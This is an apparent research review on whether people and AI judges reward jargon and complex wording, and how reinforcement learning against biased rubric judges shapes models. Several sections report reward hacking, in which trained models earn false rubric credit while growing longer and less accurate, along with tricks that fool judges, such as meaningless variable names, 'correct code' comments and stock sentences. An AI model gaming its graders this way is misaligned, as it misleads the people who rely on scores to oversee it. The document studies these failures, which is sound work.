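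Trusting someone whose reasoning you can't follow is often sensible. Most people who accept what physicists say about black holes couldn't check the calculations. But a reader who takes every obscure passage as a sign of depth can no longer discover that a trusted author has nothing to say. Sperber argues that overappreciation can also keep growing across a whole population. This could happen, for example, if each new admirer gives other readers another reason to trust the author.

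Armstrong describes the best-known demonstration of misplaced trust. In the early 1970s, researchers hired a distinguished-looking actor and introduced him as Dr. Fox, with an impressive but fictitious biography. He lectured to a total of 55 psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers, educators and administrators on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", about which he knew nothing. The lecture was full of contradictions and meaningless words, but nobody in the audience realised it was nonsense. They found it clear and stimulating, so the lecture is better evidence that status and delivery can hide empty content than that people admire what they can't follow.

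Oppenheimer's Descartes experiment is a more direct test of whether an author's status protects difficult writing. Naming Descartes as the author raised students' ratings of his intelligence by 1.6 to 1.8 points, but the harder translation still lowered them, by 0.9 points when students knew who he was and 0.7 when they didn't. Each combination of translation and author information had about ten students, so the experiment could have missed a modest protective effect. The students may also have understood the paragraph well enough to see that the difficulty lay in the wording, whereas Sperber is concerned with passages that readers fail to grasp.

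### Conference reviewers from 2018 to 2025

Peer review provides much more data, and the reviewers are specialists making real decisions. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, analysed 124,615 reviews of 32,638 papers submitted to the 2018 to 2025 meetings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

Zheng measured the general complex vocabulary in each paper's abstract by counting the syllables in words of three or more syllables, relative to the abstract's length, and excluding the field's technical terms. In a food-science abstract, for example, the measure would exclude "viscoelastic" but count "necessitating".

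For each year, Zheng estimated how reviewers' scores varied with this measure, controlling for technical jargon, variation in sentence length and abstract length. The coefficient for 2018 was +0.142, meaning that an abstract whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more complex tended to score 0.142 standard deviations higher. By 2025 the coefficient was −0.015, practically zero.

The reviewers may have changed their standards, but the papers also changed over those years. To separate the two, Zheng needed a judge whose standards had stayed the same. Another research team had used one family of AI models, with one prompt, to write 81,850 reviews of ICLR papers from all eight meetings. The models produced all of these between February and April 2025. This AI judge applied the same standard to old and new papers, so a change in its coefficient could come only from a change in the papers.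 Zheng's reasoning is:

change in the human coefficient = effect of changed papers + effect of changed reviewers

change in the AI coefficient = effect of changed papers

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the effect of changed reviewers. This works even if the AI judge is inaccurate, as long as its errors are consistent.

| Meeting | Human coefficient | AI coefficient | Average complex vocabulary |
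|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 | 32.7 |
| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 | 33.4 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 | 34.3 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 | 34.9 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 | 35.7 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 | 36.3 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 | 40.7 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 | 43.2 |

The human coefficient fell unevenly, while the AI coefficient shows no clear trend. Comparing only 2018 with 2025 exaggerates the fall, because 2018 had the fewest papers and its estimate is imprecise (a standard error of 0.039). From 2018–2020 to 2023–2025, the human coefficient fell by 0.049, about a third of the drop between 2018 and 2025. Relative to the AI coefficient, the human coefficient fell by about 0.010 a year, with a 90% interval from 0.004 to 0.016.

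Zheng tested whether reviewers' scores had become less predictable from any feature of the text by repeating the analysis with 40 lists of random words in place of complex vocabulary. The average result was close to zero, and none of the lists produced as large a fall as complex vocabulary had. The human reviewers' coefficient for technical jargon did fall, from +0.085 to −0.013. Reviewers still gave higher scores to papers whose abstracts had more varied sentence lengths.

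Complex vocabulary was only weakly associated with scores, even in the early years. Vocabulary complexity at the 90th percentile, rather than at a typical level, corresponded to scores 0.075 standard deviations higher in 2018–2020 and 0.002 higher in 2023–2025. All the measured features of the abstracts together explained about 2% of the variation in human scores in 2018 and 0.2% in 2025.

I think the design's main weakness is its assumption that changes in the papers affect human and AI judges alike. Suppose reviewers never cared about vocabulary, but better researchers used to write more elaborate abstracts. Reviewers who rewarded good research would then have given higher scores to papers with complex vocabulary. Once AI tools let everyone write elaborately, that association would have weakened even if no reviewer had changed. The coefficient for an AI judge that responded to the words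 themselves would have stayed the same. Zheng tests the assumption with the random word lists but acknowledges that the design doesn't guarantee it holds. The lists can't rule out this scenario, because random words were probably never signs of good research.

The data are also observational, so the early coefficients don't prove that reviewers mistook difficult wording for good research. Zheng measured only abstracts, because every practical source of full texts was too slow or had too many accepted papers, but the AI judge read full papers. The results come from one conference and one family of models.

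The public dataset also contained revised abstracts, so Zheng recovered the originally submitted ones where possible, which made the human decline slightly steeper. For 2024, the earliest available versions dated from after the discussion with reviewers. The AI judge had read revised papers throughout.

### Why a cue loses its value when it becomes cheap

Zheng explains the reviewers' apparent change with an economic theory that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. In this theory, a signal is informative if capable people can produce it more easily than others can. Elaborate prose was some evidence of a capable author when it took skill and time to write, but a language model can now produce it from a short request.

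To see how much this matters, suppose that half of a conference's papers come from strong research teams. Elaborate prose appears in 80% of the strong teams' papers and 20% of the weak teams' papers. The probability that an elaborately written paper comes from a strong team is then:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

If AI tools raise the weak teams' share from 20% to 70%, the probability falls to:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7) = 53%

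A reviewer can now learn almost nothing from the prose, since the probability would be 50% without it. A reviewer who still treated the prose as strong evidence would overrate many weak papers.

Later economists asked how a judge should respond when people can change their behaviour to earn a better score. Zheng cites a result by Ian Ball that the best scoring rule gives a manipulable feature less weight than its statistical relationship with quality would justify, and less still as the feature becomes easier to fake. Rewarding the feature encourages people to fake it, which makes it less informative, so a lower weight makes the score more accurate.

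People who learned to judge writing by reading human authors may give too much weight to a chatbot's elaborate wording. Zheng also warns that an AI judge trained to match older human scores could keep rewarding complex vocabulary after people have stopped doing so.

The timing of the reviewers' change doesn't fit this account very well. Zheng states that reviewers for the 2023 meeting, when the human coefficient was only +0.015, worked after the release of ChatGPT. But according to the planned dates in ICLR's *Area Chair Guide*, reviewers wrote their reviews in October 2022 and authors received them on 4 November. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Some reviewers may have changed their scores during the discussion, which continued until 12 December, but most had probably settled on a score before the release.

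The coefficient had also been as low as +0.018 in 2020. Both low values could be partly chance, and other writing tools existed before ChatGPT. Under the theory, reviewers have a good reason to discount complex vocabulary, but Zheng can't show that this was why the coefficient fell, because a change of taste would look the same in the data.

### What could reconcile these findings?

Difficult wording should lower readers' opinion of the author if they blame the author for the difficulty, but it may raise their opinion if they put the difficulty down to the subject or their own lack of knowledge. In Oppenheimer's toner experiment, students who could see that the printer was at fault gave the author higher ratings. He also suggests that the effect of long words would reverse if readers came to expect difficult texts from more intelligent authors.

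A layperson who finds an expert's post about medicine difficult can easily attribute that to the subject and their own lack of training. This would explain why Zimmermann and Jucks's readers took jargon as a sign of expertise. A student who struggles with a stranger's application essay is more likely to conclude that the applicant writes badly, because the subject doesn't explain the difficulty.

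The author's status should affect this choice, but it can't explain all the results. Zimmermann and Jucks presented their authors as experts, and Armstrong told the professors that his passages came from academic journals. But the essays Hake and Williams used were supposedly written by students, who had no special authority, and the nominal style still earned higher marks. Descartes had great authority, yet readers still judged him less favorably when the translation was harder.

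Readers who know more may not always be better at recognising needless complexity. The college teachers in Hake and Williams's study seemed more discriminating than the high school teachers, but the professors in Armstrong's study gave easier passages lower ratings, even though more than 87% of them had reviewed articles for journals. Specialists know how people in their field usually write, so they may be quick to notice that a plain passage sounds unprofessional.

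Specialists can use their knowledge to check content only if they are given enough of it. Armstrong's professors rated the competence of research from its conclusions, without seeing the methods or data, so they had little to judge except the prose. An application essay gives readers just as little evidence of its author's intelligence, but there the long words lowered readers' ratings. Judges who can't check the content probably rely more on wording, but they may either reward difficult writing or penalize it.

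Many people who rate chatbot answers are probably most like Zimmermann and Jucks's readers. These raters aren't specialists in the subject, may assume the system knows more than they do, and can't easily check its answers. If they use a rubric that includes expertise, they may well give extra credit for jargon even when they find the answer harder to understand.

Readers who mistake difficult writing for expertise might change their minds if they also saw a plain version of the same answer. Someone who has read only the technical answer about why bread rises may think the subject is technical, but with both versions they could see that the yeast and the gas can be explained in plain language. These experiments provide little evidence about whether this works, because Oppenheimer and Armstrong gave each person only one version of any passage, and Zimmermann and Jucks's readers saw jargon and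 plain language in posts on different topics.

The difference matters for training because a judge who scores each answer separately against a rubric may never see a simpler alternative. People who choose between two answers see an alternative, but it usually differs in content as well as wording. Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison by using matched pairs, and they collected choices from both people and AI judges.

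## Do AI judges favour jargon and complexity more than people do?

When Bharadwaj and colleagues gave reward models and people the same matched pairs of answers, the reward models chose the jargon-filled answer more than twice as often as people did. The evidence is less clear for prompted judges, which are general-purpose language models that grade answers by following written instructions. Some older ones rated obscure or padded work more favourably, but the 2026 models in one test penalised both padding and invented citations.

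### Reward models and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers. GPT-4o answered each question, then made a matched pair by rewriting its answer once with advanced jargon for "a technically proficient audience" and once in simple language for non-experts.

Four reward models scored both answers. Three people, recruited online in the United States and the United Kingdom, also read each pair, chose an answer or declared a tie, and explained their choice. One answer won a majority of votes in 91 of the 100 pairs.

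Two measures compare the judges with the people:

skew = (pairs in which the judge prefers the jargon answer) ÷ (all pairs)

miscalibration = (pairs in which the judge and the human majority disagree) ÷ (all pairs)

Suppose that, out of ten pairs of answers, people prefer the jargon answer in pairs 1 and 2, and a judge prefers it in pairs 3 and 4. Both have a skew of 20%, but they disagree on four pairs, so the judge's miscalibration is 40%.

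The reward models had an average skew of 47.5% for jargon, compared with 20.9% for people. Their miscalibration was over 50%, which sounds like a strong preference for jargon, but they actually chose the plain answer slightly more often than not. They disagreed with people so often because their choices had so little to do with people's choices. A judge that picked the jargon answer in a random 47.5% of pairs would disagree with the human majority on:

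(0.475 × 0.791) + (0.525 × 0.209) = 48.5% of pairs

A judge that always picked the plain answer would disagree on only 20.9%.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues' reported agreement rate implies that all three people agreed on only about a third of the pairs, so three other people might often have produced a different majority. The difference in skew is more reliable, because it is 27 points and each percentage, based on 91 pairs, has a standard error of about 5 points.

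These people's choices would push a model firmly towards plain wording, while the reward models' choices would push it towards plain wording on some questions and jargon on others. Judging by skew alone, the main effect of replacing the people with these reward models would be to remove most of the pressure to write plainly. But skew doesn't measure the size of the score differences, which also matters in training.

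The comparison favours plain language, because GPT-4o wrote the jargon versions for technical readers and the voters were general readers. Specialists might have chosen jargon more often. The pairs may also differ in content, because the jargon prompts, unlike the prompts for changing an answer's length, did not tell GPT-4o to keep everything else the same.

### How a slight imbalance in training data could matter

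All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference data, Skywork, which includes *HelpSteer2*, so they are not four independent pieces of evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to label which answers contained jargon in 2,500 pairs from this collection. When only one answer in a pair contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time.

A reward model typically learns scores that fit this formula:

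probability that people choose A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If jargon were the only difference between two answers, a 54.4% preference would correspond to a small bonus of ln(0.544 ÷ 0.456) = 0.18. If the jargon answer were already 2 points better for other reasons, the bonus would raise its predicted chance of winning only from 88% to 90%. But if the two answers were otherwise equal, the bonus would decide the winner every time. A slight imbalance in the data can therefore cause a large skew on matched pairs. The actual skew was 47.5%, so the reward models had not learned a uniform bonus for jargon and must have favoured it only in some answers.

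Jargon won slightly more often in the training data, even though people rejected it in about four fifths of the matched pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that this is because features such as jargon usually occur together with others, whereas their pairs isolated the jargon and made it easier to notice. For example, an answer that names gluten may also explain more about why bread rises. If people chose that answer for its explanation, the data would make it look as if they valued the word itself.

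The pattern was similar across all five features studied: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On the matched pairs, the reward model tended to choose the answer with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people mildly disfavoured it (−0.12). Retraining the reward models on examples in which the jargon answer loses reduced their preference for jargon, so the models had probably learned at least part of that preference from their training data.

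### Prompted judges and vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answer was better, without giving any criteria. These judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, not jargon. They also chose the more flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The finding that models disagreed with people on more than half the jargon pairs applies only to the reward models.

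Vague answers can also look expert. For these pairs, GPT-4o rewrote answers to "sound comprehensive" by mentioning many aspects of a topic without explaining any of them. One question was how researchers had studied chatbots' ability to ask clarifying questions. The specific answer describes what particular kinds of models made possible, while the vague one calls the subject "multifaceted" and lists headings such as data, technology and applications. A judge looking for depth might credit the vague answer for covering so much, although a reader would learn little from it.

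The reward models chose the vague answer in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. The human evidence is weaker for vagueness than for jargon, because the questions needed specialist knowledge and the researchers did the voting themselves. They knew what they were testing, and they had chosen research questions because a vague answer to one would be a clear flaw.

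AI judges can recognise hard text when prompted to. In *Readability Reconsidered*, a simple prompted judge's readability ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.5 to 0.7 across five datasets. So if a prompted judge rewards obscure writing, it may be because it wasn't instructed to consider whether the intended reader could follow the text.

### Code with meaningless names

Computer code is unusually well suited to testing how needless complexity affects judges, because a programmer can make it harder to read without changing what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 short programs in five programming languages, half of them correct and half incorrect. AI judges had to decide which were correct by reading them, without running them.

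The researchers replaced variable names like "total_sum" with random strings of 24 letters. In a separate test, they added working functions that the program never used. The table shows Gemini 2.0 Flash's verdicts on the Python programs.

| Version of the program | Correct programs judged correct | Wrong programs judged correct | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.7% | 36.5% | 43.2 |
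| Random 24-letter names | 84.3% | 48.2% | 36.1 |
| One unused function | 81.6% | 43.2% | 38.4 |
| Eight unused functions | 89.3% | 53.4% | 36.0 |

Both changes made the judge more lenient and less able to tell correct programs from wrong ones. With eight unused functions, it accepted more than half of the wrong programs. Across all the judges and languages, random names moved verdicts towards "correct" in 80% of cases. A single unused function had no consistent effect.

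Moon and colleagues suggest that the judges may treat long names as a sign of sophistication. Another possibility is that the names make mistakes harder to find, and that a judge that finds no mistake rates the program correct. Wrong programs gained more than correct ones, which fits this explanation. It would also explain why random two-letter names had an effect, since these hardly look sophisticated. An obscure answer in ordinary prose could benefit in the same way, if the judge can't work out what it means and so finds nothing to mark down.

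Adding unused functions also made the programs up to six times as long, so the effect may partly be a preference for length. The researchers didn't ask people to judge the same programs, although they expect people would find the random names harder to read. The AI judges they tested also date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Citations and other signs of authority

Moon and colleagues also added a comment to some programs attributing them to an expert. This had a weaker and less consistent effect than the comment "correct code". With the "correct code" comment, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 83% of the correct Python programs instead of 49%, and 42% of the wrong ones instead of 17%.

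Citations are a more common sign of expertise in prose. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added invented books, web addresses and quotations to one answer in a pair and measured how often a judge's choice changed. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in how often each judge chose the answer with the citation.

| Judge | Citation added to the worse answer | Citation added to the better answer |
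|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded the invented citations, but every later judge penalised them. The penalty may be justified, since the citations were fake and some were implausible. Only a test with real citations could show whether these judges penalise citations in general.

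The judges' reaction to padding changed in a similar way. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the worse answer 13 points more often when it was padded, whereas all five of the 2026 judges chose the better answer 10 to 19 points less often when that answer was padded.

The 2026 judges also chose the clearer of two equally correct answers 94 to 98% of the time. This is encouraging, but many of the less clear answers were full of slang, so the judges could reject them without disliking complexity. But at least one, about visiting the storks at a zoo, was pompous and described a longer walk as "an elongated duration of ambulation".

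Lukassen and colleagues did not collect human votes. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared four openly available AI judges with researchers who had already voted on 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. When length and content were accounted for, the researchers slightly preferred answers that drew on more varied sources but had fewer citations in total. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points.

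The AI judges preferred varied sources more strongly than people did (5.2 to 7.5 points, compared with 1.8), but none clearly rewarded having more citations, and one, a model trained specifically to judge answers, penalised it by 12.8 points. In a second dataset of 169 pairs, people penalised answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists, while the AI judges showed no comparable effect. Only the people could open the cited sources.

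Judges can also take signs of effort as evidence of quality. In *DSArena* (2026), people and three AI judges compared data analyses by AI agents, which use tools to run code, for example. People chose the analysis with more tool use 60.6% of the time, and the AI judges did so 67.9% of the time. The gap was similar for the number of files produced. More tool use may well mean a better analysis, so part of this preference could be justified. People favoured visually rich reports more than the AI judges did.

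### Style and the overall verdict

When a rubric lists separate criteria, such as accuracy and clarity, a judge's overall verdict depends on how much weight it gives each. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked AI judges for an overall preference and separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Across the models being judged, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.88 with correctness and only 0.11 with conciseness.

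This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because a judge that already favoured an answer might have rated its style highly for that reason. So the researchers also altered one model's answers and measured how much its score fell.

| Change to the answers | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording, without synonyms or unusual words | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
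| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

This judge penalised a sarcastic but accurate answer far more than a polite answer with a serious mistake, so it clearly gave too much weight to tone. But removing unusual words lowered the score very little, so rich vocabulary was only a small part of the style it rewarded. The large penalty for short answers suggests that it favoured fuller ones, although extreme shortening may also have removed useful explanations.

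Newer judges still react strongly to tone. When Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, the 2026 judges chose it 55 to 77 percentage points less often. Judges may be right to penalise an angry tone in an explanation of arithmetic, but when both answers are correct, a drop this large means tone heavily influences which one they choose.

AI judges also show stronger preferences than people in other comparisons, but not always for harder writing. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), AI judges and people compared short stories from two kinds of model. The AI judges favoured one kind in 89% of comparisons, but it received only 58% of the human votes. Its stories had shorter sentences, and the judges tended to rate stories with longer sentences as less engaging (a correlation of −0.70). Stories with more varied vocabulary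 also tended to score lower on four of the five qualities rated.

AI judges can also favour formatting more than people do. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges chose answers with headings, lists and bold type 17 to 40 percentage points more often than people did. The human comparison used only 30 pairs of answers and two voters, one of them a researcher on the project.

Zheng's study of conference reviews is still the best long-term comparison of how AI and human judges treat complex vocabulary itself. The coefficient for complex vocabulary stayed small and positive for an AI judge but fell to about zero for humans.

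### Essay scoring before and after language models

Companies used computers to score essays long before chatbots existed. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) explain in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* that early systems predicted human marks from features such as essay length, sentence complexity and variety of vocabulary. Good essays tend to have these features, but students can also produce them without writing well.

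Les Perelman, who had directed a writing programme at MIT, worked with students to build a program that turned a few keywords into grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Automated scoring systems gave its essays high marks, including e-rater, a widely used system from the Educational Testing Service, which runs the GRE admissions test. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes early studies in which simpler tricks raised essay scores, such as repeating whole paragraphs or inserting phrases like "on the other hand".

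Walsh and Ivan tested for the same weaknesses in a newer system that uses GPT-5-series models to score a test of students' personal and professional skills. Students read about a situation, such as two friends disagreeing over how to run a group project, and write a few sentences about what the people involved should do. The language model checks the answer for relevant behaviour, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict. A simpler statistical model combines these findings into a score from 1 to 5. The researchers had developed the system using 26,571 answers scored by trained people.

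For the experiment, GPT-5 mini rewrote 545 answers at six other reading levels, with the aim of keeping their meaning. The system then scored every version.

| Average Flesch-Kincaid grade | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 2.89 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 3.00 |
| 6.5 | 48.9 | 3.05 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 3.10 |
| 8.6 | 47.7 | 3.08 |
| 10.5 (original answers) | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| 13.2 | 48.9 | 3.22 |

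The hardest versions were ten grades above the easiest but scored only 0.33 points higher. In one example, the system gave the same score, 4.6, to a student's answer at grade 11.7 and a rewrite at grade 2.5 that replaced words such as "collaboration" and "acknowledging". These results are strong evidence that an AI scoring system doesn't have to reward difficult wording much.

Scores still rise slightly with reading grade. The easiest versions were also the shortest, so they may have lost some content, but length doesn't explain the whole rise. The versions at grades 6.5 and 13.2 had the same average length, and the harder ones scored 0.17 points higher. That is about 0.15 standard deviations, which would rarely matter to a student, though small advantages can add up in training.

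The system was also robust to two other tricks. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82, whereas the same trick had raised scores in an earlier system by nearly a point on a six-point scale. Adding a sentence that named the skill being tested had almost no effect. But adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgemental raised the average to 3.28, more than the hardest rewrites did. That sentence describes relevant behaviour, but any student could memorise it.

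Walsh and Ivan designed their system to ignore the quality of the writing, so the result doesn't show what an AI judge does by default. They work for Acuity Insights, the company that runs the test, and they examined only one system and one test. Nobody scored the rewritten answers by hand, so the result doesn't show whether the reading level would have affected people more or less than it affected the system.

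### Which differences between judges matter?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models that were built on older models, had learned from people's general preferences, and gave an overall score. Walsh and Ivan tested a scoring system that prompted newer models to look for specific behaviour. Any of these differences could explain why the two differed so much in their sensitivity to wording.

Specific criteria probably help, because a judge checking for a way to resolve a conflict can find one in simple or difficult language. But longer instructions are not necessarily more specific. Kucia and colleagues gave AI judges either the names of the qualities to score or a full description of each level. The full descriptions made the judges agree more closely with people when the judges gave a single overall score, but usually less closely when they gave several separate scores. Some descriptions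 used phrases such as "sophisticated control" of language, which still leave the judge to decide what counts as sophisticated.

The choice of model can affect an AI judge's leniency even more than the instructions do. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that detailed prompts reduced judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points on a task about accuracy. Switching models changed leniency by up to 56.1 points.

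Lukassen and colleagues gave all their judges the same prompt, so their results also suggest that newer models differ from older ones. Much like the MT-Bench prompt, it called for an overall choice and listed depth and level of detail among the factors to consider, yet the 2026 models still penalised padding and fake citations. Even a general prompt that credits depth may therefore do less harm with a newer judge. But none of these tests isolated jargon, and a model that penalises fake citations might still favour answers with real technical terms.

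It is harder to tell whether reward models are worse than prompted judges in general. Lukassen and colleagues tested a related kind of judge, a typed decision model, which gives a probability for each possible verdict without writing an explanation. Two of these were built on Qwen3.8-27B, which the researchers also tested as a prompted judge. When the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen as a prompted judge changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, while the two decision models changed 26 and 27. Something about the conversion, or about answering without an explanation, made them easier to influence.

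Training a model to judge doesn't always have this effect. On the larger dataset that Hou and colleagues used, the specially trained judge had almost no preference for long answers, while two of the three general-purpose models clearly preferred them.

A more direct test would give plain and jargon-filled versions of the same answers to current reward models and prompted judges, using general and specific rubrics, and collect votes from the intended readers. It should also record the scores, because a cue can change a score without changing which answer wins. For several of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, including citations, the typical decision model changed its probability by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of the prompts without changing its verdict. Counting only the winners would miss these changes, but they would still affect a policy trained on the probabilities.

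## What happens to a model trained against such a rubric?

A judge's slight preference for technical wording may have no visible effect on a model in training, or it may eventually make nearly all of the model's answers technical. A few calculations show when each outcome is likely, and experiments show what models have learned from rubrics.

### How a small bonus grows

Written as a formula, the standard training objective, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, is:

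objective = average score − β × distance from the starting model

Developers choose β, and a smaller value means a weaker penalty. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) over the answers that the policy writes. The objective is therefore the average of this quantity:

score − β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability)

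which is the same as:

−β × ln(new probability ÷ [starting probability × e^(score/β)])

Apart from a constant, the average of the second expression is −β times the distance between the policy and a distribution proportional to the part in square brackets. That distance is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. The best policy therefore gives each answer a probability proportional to:

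starting probability × e^(score/β)

Suppose 20% of a model's answers to the bread question are technical before training and the rest are plain. All of them have the same content, but the judge scores the technical ones 0.1 higher, which is about half the technical answer's advantage in the earlier bread example. The starting odds of a technical answer are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the best policy multiplies them by e^(0.1/β).

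| β | Odds multiplied by | New odds | New share of technical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.68 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 1.85 | 65% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 37 | 97% |

With a weak penalty, a bonus of a tenth of the full score is enough to make almost every answer technical. Developers usually stop training before a model reaches the best policy, so the real change would be smaller.

### Why ties matter in group training

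Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares the answers in a group, converts each score into an advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Each update favours the answers with positive advantages. Suppose two plain answers score 0.80 and two technical answers score 0.82. Subtracting the average, 0.81, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.01, gives advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1. The advantages would be the same if the technical answers had scored 1.00, because the division removes the size of the bonus, so when the answers tie on content, even a tiny preference for style determines the whole update.

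Differences in content reduce this effect. If they were unrelated to style and gave the scores a standard deviation of 0.10, a bonus of 0.02 would put the technical answers only about 0.2 ahead in average advantage, instead of 2. But the bonus would favour technical answers on every question, while content would favour them on some questions and plain answers on others.

The division also weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model. In a tied group, the gap in advantage between the two styles is at least 2, however small the original bonus was. With a gap of 2 and a β of 0.01, the multiplier in the earlier formula would be e^200. The formula is only approximate here because the advantages change as the model does, but a penalty that weak would do little to limit a consistent preference.

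The pressure towards technical wording disappears if any of the four earlier conditions fails completely. For example, if the judge ignores style, answers with the same content get the same score, so every advantage is zero.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general condition in its analysis of why models learn to agree with users' false beliefs. Training increases this agreement when it is more common among the starting model's high-scoring answers than among all its answers. The same reasoning applies to jargon and implies that a style can spread even if it lowers the average score.

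Suppose plain answers always score 0.85. Half of the technical answers score 0.95, and the other half contain a mistake and score 0.65, so technical answers average 0.80, below the plain score. At a β of 0.05, the best policy still raises the share of technical answers from 20% to 48%, because it produces more of the correct ones and almost none of the flawed ones.

### Training on medical and science rubrics

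Real rubrics credit many things at once, so calculations like these can't show which features will grow. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers per question and went through the questions five times, with β set to 0.01.

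In each subject, one run used a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another used a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the judges' work but did not influence training. The weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge on 92% of both.

After every 25 updates, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

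| Run | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medical, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, strong judge | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong judge | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the model's apparent progress was false. Versions with two and four times as many parameters showed a similar rise on the medical questions, so the problem wasn't just a weakness of a very small model.

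HealthBench, whose criteria came from physicians, provided an outside check on the medical runs. With the weak judge, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates, then fell to 0.277. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

### Three ways to fool a judge

Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 false credits by what the judge had overlooked. They found three types of error, which are easy to illustrate with criteria for the bread question:

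- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. A judge might credit "explains that gluten traps the gas and that heat sets the loaf" when the answer covers only gluten.
- In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. An answer might mention gas and stretchy dough without connecting them, and the judge might supply the connection.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, instead of the exact claim. It might credit "states that yeast makes gas from sugar" because the answer calls fermentation essential to good bread.

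The judges had instructions to credit a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so the first type of error was a failure to follow instructions. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both judges and throughout training.

Technical wording could plausibly encourage the last two types. A dense sentence about "fermentative gas liberation" sounds as if it contains the required claim, and a judge that can't follow it may infer what's missing. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't compare plain and technical versions of the same answers, so their results don't show whether wording contributed to the errors.

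### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A rubric can reward the wrong thing even if the judge applies it correctly. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical model trained with the strong judge to those of the original model on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but the original on 78.4% when they didn't. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, and the table gives the averages.

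| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85. The average answer nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

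The judges without the rubric were still told to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. The 78.4% figure might have been lower with a more neutral prompt. No humans rated these answers, although in a separate check the panel models agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts tend to agree with each other.

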